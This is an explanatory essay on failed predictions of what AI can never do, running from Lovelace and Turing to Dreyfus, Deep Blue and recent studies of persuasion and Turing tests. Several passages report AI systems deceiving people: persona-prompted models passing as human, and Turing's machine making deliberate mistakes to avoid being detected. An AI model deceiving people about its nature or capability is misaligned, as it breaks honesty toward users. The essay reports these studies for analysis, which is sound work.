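# Claims about what AI will never do, and why they keep failing

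## What it means to say that AI cannot do something

People have predicted that machines will never do certain things since the 1840s, about a century before the first electronic computers. They have said that machines will never originate anything, play good chess, understand language, show empathy or innovate. Machines now play chess far better than any person. Disputes over the other items are partly about what the systems do and partly about what the words mean. A *claim of a limit* is any statement that AI cannot do something, whether now, by some date or ever. An *in-principle limit* is stronger, because it is supposed to hold for every possible machine, or every machine of a given kind, however much engineers improve it.

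Most recent claims of this sort concern large language models, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first adjust those values until the network predicts text well, then train it further to answer questions, reason or carry out tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, explained in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that the model turns the symbol for a word into a vector, essentially a long list of numbers, that captures a lot of information about the word. The network uses these vectors instead of a dictionary.

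A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. A capability is what a system can do on a stated task, under stated conditions, at a stated rate of success. A model may solve a problem in one attempt out of ten, or solve it only with a search engine, so whether it "can" solve the problem has no answer until someone specifies the conditions and the required success rate.

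### Scope, time and object

Someone who says that AI cannot write a good joke may mean only the chatbot they tried. They may mean language models in general, because learning from text may not be enough to learn timing. Or they may mean any possible machine. Each of these claims can be about today, a date such as 2030, or all time, so the same sentence can make at least nine different claims.

The broadest of the nine claims, that no machine will ever write a good joke, is the easiest to refute, because one good joke by any machine, in any year, is enough. No number of bad jokes can prove it, so a person who believes it needs an argument about what machines are. The claim that a particular chatbot cannot write a good joke today is not refuted by another company's success, and repeated failures do support it, provided that the testers gave the model sensible instructions and a fair number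 of attempts. Refuting a claim about a method also requires checking that the successful system used that method. For example, if a language model passes each chess position to a separate chess program, its success does not show that language models can play chess.

People often move from the narrow claim to the wide one. Barchart's *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter* reported Hinton's 2025 complaint that every time a system makes a mistake, people want to conclude that it never understood the question. He thinks developers can get past such failures. He may be too confident about that, but he is right to object to the inference, because a mistake is evidence about one system at one time.

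Then there is the question of what exactly the machine is supposed to be unable to do, which can be any of four things.

It can be the *output*: the joke, the proof, the move. A test bears on this directly.

The claim can be about the process behind the output, as when someone grants that a model gave the right answer but says it only remembered that answer. Researchers can test this kind of claim too, though less directly, by rewording the problem, withholding information or slowing the system down, and seeing whether it still succeeds. But the critic has to say beforehand what the right sort of process would look like.

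Some claims that AI cannot do something are about the experience that accompanies the output in a person. Engadget's *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* describes a Chinese robot, the Yansyn-X2, that shed a tear at a conference in Shanghai in 2026 after a demonstrator asked it to. According to its maker, software judges from the conversation that sadness is appropriate, motors rearrange the silicone face, and a small pump releases liquid at the corner of the eye. The demonstration shows that a machine can produce a tear on request, but not whether a machine can be sad, and there is no test for that which all sides accept. Hinton holds that AI has just as much subjective experience as people have, according to Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*, which relays an interview he gave to *The Telegraph*. Many people find that absurd, and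 a benchmark score will not change either side's mind.

Finally, the claim can mean that AI lacks the *standing* to do something. A witness swears an oath, and a company director signs the accounts and answers for them. Law and custom give these roles to persons, so a machine that drafted flawless accounts would still not be accountable for them unless law or custom changed.

Many "never" claims in the business press are about standing, or something close to it. Dodds (2026), in *AI Will Never Replace This One Thing, 6 Business Leaders Warn*, asked six executives which parts of their operations they never plan to hand over to AI. Their answers describe decisions that an executive can make however good the software gets. Nadin (2026), in *There's one thing AI will never be able to replace*, points to advertisements that show real performers and physical sets, and argues that audiences value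 evidence that people made the work. No machine can supply a human origin, so that part of the claim is safe. But the claim also depends on audiences continuing to care about human origin, and their tastes could change.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Five human skills AI still can't match* (2026), Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School mentions the salesperson whose clients have trusted them for ten years. That trust is hard to transfer to a machine or to a new human colleague, so the salesperson's advantage comes more from shared history than from being human.

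### Will AI never persuade?

Entrepreneur's *The 1 Skill AI Will Never Master*, an opinion article in circulation in late 2026, uses nearly all of these readings in its argument. It claims that AI will never be able to persuade "by itself", no matter how advanced it gets. The claim therefore covers all AI, forever. The ability in question is less clear, because the article defines persuasion, "understood properly", as "shared action" without explaining the phrase.

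The contributor concedes that AI can research a subject, build arguments, answer objections, fit a message to conservatives or progressives, and make up stories to go with it, but claims that it falls short as a persuader in three ways. A persuader must put the other party first, which requires relating to them as one person to another, and AI is not a person. AI leads with logic, whereas people feel first and reason afterwards. And AI cannot read tone or body language, or bring warmth and charisma to a meeting.

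A direct test was already public in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the three experiments on opinions, each participant rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated the stance again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue mainly by giving information.

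The human persuaders were much stronger than the usual paid volunteers. To form one group, the researchers held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and took roughly the top tenth. Another group consisted of competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

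| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift relative to control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the other rows pool three experiments. Measured the same way, within a single experiment, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their gain of 1.0 point could easily be due to chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded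 the AI average.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

If persuading means getting people to change their minds or give money, the "never" claim is already false. A claim only about the present would have been true not long before, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems could not match professional debaters. Adding "by itself" would not rescue the "never" claim. Researchers picked the charity and wrote the model's instructions, but the canvassers did not pick the charity either, and that does not mean they failed to persuade.

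The contributor's point about logic concerns how AI persuades, and half of it holds up. The AI's advantage did come from information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, against 54 words and about 95 seconds for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it used about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, though 13 is a small sample and the researchers cannot say why more claims persuade better. The number of claims seems to have mattered more than their accuracy. But the contributor was wrong to expect that a fact-heavy approach would fail with creatures who feel first. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values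 or attentive listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

Some settings remain untested. All the conversations were in writing, so charisma and body language could not have an effect. They were also between strangers, and the most anyone could give away was a pound. Experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than debaters, and a friend or a family doctor might do better still. The study cites work in which video added little to the effect of political messages, but it did not compare AI and human persuaders face to face. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, so neither achieved much persuasion if only lasting change counts.

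This supports the claim that nobody has yet shown AI doing it in face-to-face conversations or long-standing relationships, but not the contributor's claim that it never will. Even the remark that AI cannot read tone seems doubtful as a statement about all machines, since the makers of the weeping robot advertise software that analyses tone.

When the contributor asked ChatGPT and Gemini about their limitations, ChatGPT's answer stressed that it cannot experience emotions. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's description of itself depends on the text it learned from and on how its developers trained it to talk about itself. A claim to have emotions would be equally weak evidence. In any case, the participants in the donation experiment gave money even though nobody had settled whether AI can feel.

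The remaining possibility is that the claim is true by definition. Perhaps "shared action" means that two people, each with needs of their own, come to act together. A machine is not a person, so no experiment could ever show it taking part. This use of the term is coherent, and someone might well care whether a human being stood behind the appeal that moved them. But then the definition alone excludes AI, and "no matter how advanced it gets" adds nothing. The contributor also draws practical advice from the claim, that AI will only ever be a supplementary tool for persuading people in business and leadership. That advice depends on what AI can get people to do, which the definition doesn't settle, so it would be bad advice for a charity deciding how to staff its next text campaign.

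### Hinton's "not yet"

Hinton's own list of human strengths, by contrast, names three areas in which people still lead: creativity at the highest level, manual dexterity and empathy. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported in late 2026 that he described all three as things AI has not mastered *yet*. His claim is about current systems, and at least the first two items concern output, so anyone can check them.

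Hinton thinks only the best human artists are still ahead of AI in creativity. He thinks AI could already write a new episode of the crime series *CSI*. In Valence's *AI Unpacked with Geoffrey Hinton*, he rejects the idea that language models do routine work while creativity belongs to people, citing the models' scores on a standard creativity test.

The claim that robots lack human dexterity has firmer support. Ginger River Review's *The People Teaching China's Robots to Work* translates a Chinese reporter's account of a temporary job producing training data for robots, which involved squeezing a toothpaste tube 240 times in a day with electrodes on the fingers. Robots remain far behind people even in some simple tasks. Engadget reports that NEO, a $20,000 home robot, still needs human operators to control it remotely. The same article reports that a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 9.39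 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, so the claim that robots cannot match the human body would have been much worse than Hinton's.

The claim about empathy is again ambiguous. Hinton observes that AI answers sometimes receive higher empathy ratings than doctors' answers, and NDTV's report distinguishes sounding empathetic from feeling empathy. If the claim is about feeling empathy, it cannot be checked in the same way as the other two.

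"Not yet" cannot fail as a forecast because it sets no deadline, and Hinton gives no year for any of the three skills. His list can be checked as a description of the present, for example by comparing how a robot hand and a person handle a tube of toothpaste. To turn it into a forecast, he would have to say how well the hand must do, and by when. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in October 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had proved wrong, according to the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika. Hinton replied that he was describing a serious risk and not predicting particular events. Their dispute was mainly about catastrophe, and the list of skills does not depend on who is right.

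## Lovelace, Jefferson and Turing: the first lists of what machines could never do, 1842 to 1950

Creativity and empathy, two of the three items on Hinton's list, resemble items on a list that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1950. One item on Turing's list goes back to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, and added long notes of her own.

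### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

The engine was to take its instructions from punched cards, an idea from the Jacquard loom. Lovelace was mostly enthusiastic about the engine in *Notes by the Translator*. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, but she saw no definite limit to what the new machine could do in mathematics. She thought it might even work on things other than numbers, and could perhaps compose pieces of any complexity if someone expressed the relations between musical notes in suitable symbols.

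In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine's powers and wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. It could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths.

In 1949 the physicist Douglas Hartree quoted this remark and added that it did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn, though the machines of Lovelace's day did not seem to have this property. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing agreed with Hartree and argued that the Analytical Engine may have been able to originate something even though Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe it could. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate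 any machine that moves between distinct states. If any such machine can originate something, the engine could have done so too.

On this reading, Lovelace was describing one design on the evidence of 1843, not stating a limit on what any machine could do. Her words about "pretensions" fit this reading well, but her next sentence fits less well, because every programmed computer does what people know how to order it to do. Still, that sentence is less restrictive than it sounds, since people can know how to order a machine to learn without knowing what it will do once it has learned.

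### Jefferson's sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon in Manchester, asked for more than originality. In his 1949 address *The mind of mechanical man*, he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He thought that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, though it could easily be made to signal such feelings artificially.

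A good sonnet would therefore not have satisfied him unless it had the right cause and the machine was aware of having written it. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this standard means that the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, none of us could be sure that anybody else thinks. In practice we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

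Turing then imagined an oral examination in which an examiner asks the writer of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could sustain such answers. He took the phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

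The examination is a good test of whether the candidate understands the poem, since a recording could not answer the questions, but a poor test of whether the candidate felt anything. Jefferson could also decline the choice that Turing offered him. He could believe that other people have feelings because they have brains and bodies like his own, and this reason does not extend to computers. *Can Machines Think*, an early article in the journal *Philosophy*, takes a similar position. If a machine repeated "I feel toothache", we would not attach the same significance to it as we would if a person said it.

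Turing expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to abandon it once they saw its implications. That forecast looks wrong, because many people still hold Jefferson's view even though chatbots can now discuss a sonnet roughly as Turing imagined.

### Turing's list of disabilities

Turing's paper answers nine objections, including one from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic. The section "Arguments from Various Disabilities" covers the objection that machines may do everything mentioned so far, but no one will ever make one do X. In Turing's examples of X, a machine would supposedly never be kind, friendly, resourceful or beautiful, have initiative or a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, or make mistakes. Nor would it fall in love, make someone fall in love with it, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly, think about itself, behave as variously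 as a person or do something really new.

Turing noted that people usually offered no support for these statements. He thought they were mostly generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless when that purpose changed slightly. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He argued that much of the narrowness came from a lack of storage, and that until recently a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

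This explains how someone could come to believe a false claim, but does not show that the claim is false. Anyone who concludes from many failed "never" claims that the next one must fail too is generalising in the same way.

Turing also suspected that many of these claims were disguised forms of Jefferson's argument. Suppose an engineer describes a machine that notices when someone is in trouble and helps them. If the objector answers that the machine doesn't really care, then no behaviour would have counted as kindness. Turing thought that explaining how the machine would work only makes matters worse, because the method has to be mechanical and the listener finds it "really rather base". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 1948 report in which Turing had already written that one person may regard an object as intelligent while another does not because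 he has found out the rules of its behaviour. Researchers now call a version of this the AI effect.

The reaction is still common. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a recent article on the language people use about AI, says of AI systems, "They do not think; they compute." It also suggests that we would view a program's output differently if something obviously mechanical, like Babbage's engine, had produced it. We probably would, even though the output would be the same.

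Still, the method sometimes matters, and Turing thought so too. He dismissed the recorded sonnet, and in a 1951 broadcast that Gonçalves also quotes, he called it cheating to arrange a machine's education so that the machine automatically grows into a form its makers intended. A recording is a problem because it will fail on the next question, but someone who says a machine is "only computing" has not named any question it will fail on.

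Turing answered a few of the items individually. He wrote that someone might build a machine that enjoys strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He added that the lack of such shared pleasures makes friendship between people and machines harder. On mistakes, he argued that a machine that draws general conclusions from experience will sometimes draw wrong ones, even if none of its parts break down. He also argued that a machine can be the subject of its own thought in the sense that it can help write its own programs, or predict what a change to its structure would do. He gave no separate answers about kindness, humour or telling right from wrong. For those, he offered reasons to distrust the objectors, which is weaker than showing that a machine could do these things.

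### Does surprise show originality?

Turing also answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own "original work" did not simply grow from a seed planted by a teacher. He then restated the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and said that machines surprised him frequently. This was usually because he had calculated in a hurry, for instance by assuming that two voltages were equal when they were not. He expected critics to say that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

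That is a fair answer to the critics, but it doesn't make surprise good evidence of originality. Surprise depends on what the observer expected. Lottery results surprise nearly everyone, but the lottery machine has not originated anything. Turing's example mostly shows his own carelessness. Original work can also cause little surprise, as when a mathematician finds the first proof of a theorem that everybody already believed.

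Turing's surprises do refute the idea that a computer can only give people what they already know. He traced this idea to the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Lovelace had not made that mistake. She pointed out that the Analytical Engine needed only a sequence of operations and some starting numbers, and that nobody had to do the calculation beforehand. So she accepted that the engine could print results no one had seen, but still denied that it originated anything. By "originate" she must have meant something more demanding, perhaps finding a mathematical relation that nobody had told the machine how to find.

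Turing's remark about teachers answers Lovelace better than his remark about surprise. If a composer can be original despite what she learned from her teachers, then a machine's reliance on its programmers or training text does not automatically make it unoriginal. One would have to look at how far its output goes beyond what it was given, as recent tests of novelty try to do.

### The imitation game

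Turing considered "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the basic version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people know, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

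Typed messages keep appearance and voice out of the contest, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about 30 seconds to answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

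The game was meant to make it unnecessary to argue over each item on the list. An interrogator who thinks machines have no sense of humour can try a joke. Beauty does not matter because the interrogator cannot see the witnesses, and a machine only has to talk convincingly about enjoying strawberries. Jefferson would probably not have accepted talk as a substitute for enjoyment. Turing conceded that a machine might lose the game because it thinks very differently from a person, so losing would not show that a machine cannot think.

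According to Gonçalves, Turing emphasized language as a concession to critics. He had been content with chess as a first test until 1949, when Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi raised their objections. His critics dismissed chess because it follows rules, and regarded language as the hallmark of thought. Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment and notes that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never considered running it. But Turing also made a checkable prediction about it. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them after five minutes.

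### Turing tests with language models

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the most careful check so far. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and human witnesses, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they believed was human.

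The AI witnesses were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background information about the game and recent news. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later experiment with 205 online workers, all conversations lasted 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person.

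| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
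| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A rate of 50 percent means the interrogator did no better than chance. Turing's forecast required only 30 percent, a low threshold that ELIZA nearly reached with the online workers. Even so, his date of around 2000 was too early. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators in earlier three-party tests identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time. The forecast was also too optimistic about storage. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable values, which take up thousands of times the space Turing allowed, though a smaller program might also succeed.

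*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a much smaller Finnish replication, reports a similar result. The researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the result doesn't rule out that judges are really right about twice as often as they are wrong.

Critics mostly accept that the models pass and dispute what it means. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who says that language models arguably do pass, but by fooling people. He calls the current enthusiasm for chatbots a dangerous echo of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see a mind in a simple program. ELIZA's results give him some support, since a program with almost no understanding won 23 percent of its games. But some interrogators judged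 ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Gullibility alone also cannot explain why the models with a persona did so much better than ELIZA, or why GPT-4.5 beat the real people it was paired with.

The persona is a more serious problem, because without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with none would admit to being an AI. Gonçalves holds that Turing meant to exclude machines engineered specifically to pass, and a persona chosen after trials of five prompts and seven models comes close to such engineering. However, Turing's remark about deliberate arithmetic mistakes shows that he was prepared to allow some coaching.

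The interrogators' questions also affected what they could find out. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 percent. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, which is not the same as intelligence. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something.

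Gonçalves nevertheless considers passing the test a scientific discovery, because it showed that a machine can master human language by learning from patterns of use instead of handwritten rules. Using words properly was one item on the 1950 list, and in a typed conversation of up to 15 minutes, the best of these models did it well enough that people could not pick out the human.

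## Chess, Go and what counts as intelligence, 1957 to 2016

Turing's critics had dismissed chess as a test of thinking because it follows rules, but AI researchers went on using it for decades. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and AI, notes that they have often called chess and Go the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly used in genetics research. A game has fixed rules and usually a clear winner, so a forecast about chess is much easier to check than one about kindness or humour. The two best-known early forecasts about computer chess were both wrong, one because it overestimated computers and the other because it underestimated them.

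### Simon's ten years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a talk in November 1957 that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. In the same period, he said, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

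Simon had some grounds for optimism about chess. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board. A year later, an IBM computer played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Simon was working with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw on a program that used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which moves to examine closely. He believed chess masters relied on such rules. If so, researchers could discover them by recording what masters said and where they looked, and write them into a program.

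In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared these hopes with what had happened since. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener was telling philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies well into the game. But the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

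Something similar happened in mathematics. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and that historians credit the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. The program's author predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not.

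Dreyfus saw the same sequence in every branch of AI he examined except pattern recognition, which had no easy early success. Researchers quickly solved the simple cases and assumed the rest would follow, but then progress slowed. He remarked that by their definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

### Dreyfus's four areas

Dreyfus argued that intelligent activity falls into separate areas and that digital computers could master only two of them. This went further than saying that Simon's predicted dates were too early.

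| Area | What marks it | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context are irrelevant | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| II. Non-formal | Meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Totally intractable |
| III. Simple formal | Rules are explicit and the possibilities manageable | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading typed pages | Programmable |
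| IV. Complex formal | Rules are explicit but there are too many possibilities to go through | Chess, Go, proofs in undecidable areas of mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent |

He thought that people cope with areas II and IV by means of three forms of information processing that digital computers lack.

Dreyfus called the first *fringe consciousness*, a background awareness that guides attention. Simon had quoted a chess player who began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended." Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed. The player could hardly have checked every piece and its possible defenders, since Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus concluded that the player had "zeroed in" on a promising part of the board before "counting out", or working through moves and replies.

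*Essence/accident discrimination* means separating what matters in a problem from what does not. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program planned solutions to logic problems, but only after they had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight, and the programmers had already done it.

The last was *ambiguity tolerance*, the ability to leave a meaning vague until a decision requires more precision. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are also open. A program that has to settle every meaning before it can use any of them will go round in a circle. Dreyfus found the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is coming, but judging these requires knowing which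 pieces are in danger.

Hubert Dreyfus's argument for a permanent limit on computers started with the example of betting on horses. Age, jockey and past results usually decide the matter, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list every fact that might matter. A computer that tried to examine them all would never finish, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes miss the decisive one. He thought people keep this open-ended background at the fringes of consciousness.

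The second half of this argument is weak, because people miss decisive facts too. A bettor who has never heard of the quarrel will lose money on that horse. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, made this objection in a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He wrote that Dreyfus kept switching between two kinds of intelligence, a superhuman, infallible kind in his proof that machines cannot be intelligent and the ordinary kind in his attacks on AI research.

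Dreyfus's horse-racing argument does not apply to chess, even on his own terms, because the rules determine everything that can matter. He admitted that the obstacle in chess was only practical. But he also wrote that the difference of degree between simple and complex games "turns out in practice to be a difference in kind", and he expected no significant progress in areas II and IV until there were computers of an entirely different sort, perhaps resembling the brain.

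### The game against Mac Hack

Dreyfus reported that one chess program had lost to a ten-year-old, and he wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Both statements were about the past and present, but in the popular version of the story he declared that no computer could ever beat a ten-year-old at chess and then lost to a computer himself.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, and reported with obvious pleasure that Dreyfus was "very roundly trounced". A computing newsletter printed the moves, adding only Dreyfus's line about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not a prediction. Papert asked whether he would have bothered to state it if he had known a strong program was about to appear.

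Dreyfus was right about his wording, and one weak player's defeat was poor evidence of how far computer chess would go. He described himself as a rank amateur. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, says even that is too generous and calls him a beginner.

But the game did create a problem for Dreyfus's theory, as Papert explained. Papert said that Greenblatt's program played creditable tournament chess. If Dreyfus thought this was insignificant because the program was no champion, then the limit he claimed applied only to playing better than most people, and he had no reason to call researchers deluded for aiming at ordinary human ability. If he thought it was significant, then his reasoning had misled him about chess, and he was using the same reasoning about translation and perception.

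Papert also objected to treating computer chess as a yes-or-no question. "Some computers can play chess to some degree", he wrote, and someone claiming a useful limit should specify which computers and how well. He complained that Dreyfus never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do, and that when one method failed, Dreyfus assumed the problem was unsolvable.

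Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI had stagnated. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* gave good evidence of stagnation in machine translation. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years, and researchers had mainly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are. Anthony Oettinger, a pioneer of machine translation, called the outlook grim for anyone still hoping for fully automatic, high-quality translation. Progress on reading machines had also been disappointing. In 1957 one researcher promised a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance, but in 1963 Oettinger expected such devices to manage only very uniform text, such as ordinary typing.

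Dreyfus's explanation of these failures has held up better than his forecast. He argued that programmers would not get a machine to handle everyday language by writing down explicit definitions and rules, because too much depends on context. Today's language models learned to translate well without handwritten rules. Dreyfus also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wondered whether one could build a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network. However, Dreyfus was wrong to insist that the digital computer itself was the obstacle. Today's neural networks run on digital computers, so the limit he identified applied only to one way of programming them.

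### Levy's bet and Hofstadter's speculation

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish International Master, bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won the bet. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in a formal challenge match until 1977, because no program was good enough. In 1978 he defeated CHESS 4.7, which ran on a large mainframe, at an exhibition in Toronto. Another decade passed before programs began to beat some of the best players.

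Levy's claim about the limits of computers held. He named the person to beat and set a deadline, so nobody had to argue afterwards about what he meant. He also made no claim about what machines are, and he could accept that a computer would overtake him in 1985 without retracting anything.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, went much further a year after Levy's victory. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat the best human players. A program might someday be able to beat anyone, but it would be generally intelligent and have moods of its own. It might turn down a game, saying that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

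The world champion, Garry Kasparov, made the same connection in 1989 after beating a predecessor of IBM's Deep Blue. According to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a thesis on the later matches, he said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people. He thought that was impossible, so he concluded that no computer would beat the champion. The argument is valid, but it depends on the assumption that the best chess player could also do all the rest.

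### Deep Blue

Deep Blue could only play chess, and it did so by searching. In the simplest form of search, the program lists every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply, down to a chosen depth. It scores each position at that depth with a formula that covers things such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its own best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

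Looking ahead is difficult because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each move. Papert took 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for checkers. At those rates, looking six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, involves about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. Hoekenga reports that Deep Blue used 480 purpose-built chess chips across 30 processors and examined an average of 200 million moves per second. At that speed, 729 million sequences take less than four seconds, but looking two moves further takes almost an hour. Programs therefore save time by skipping lines that cannot change the result and looking deeper in active positions, such as during a series of captures.

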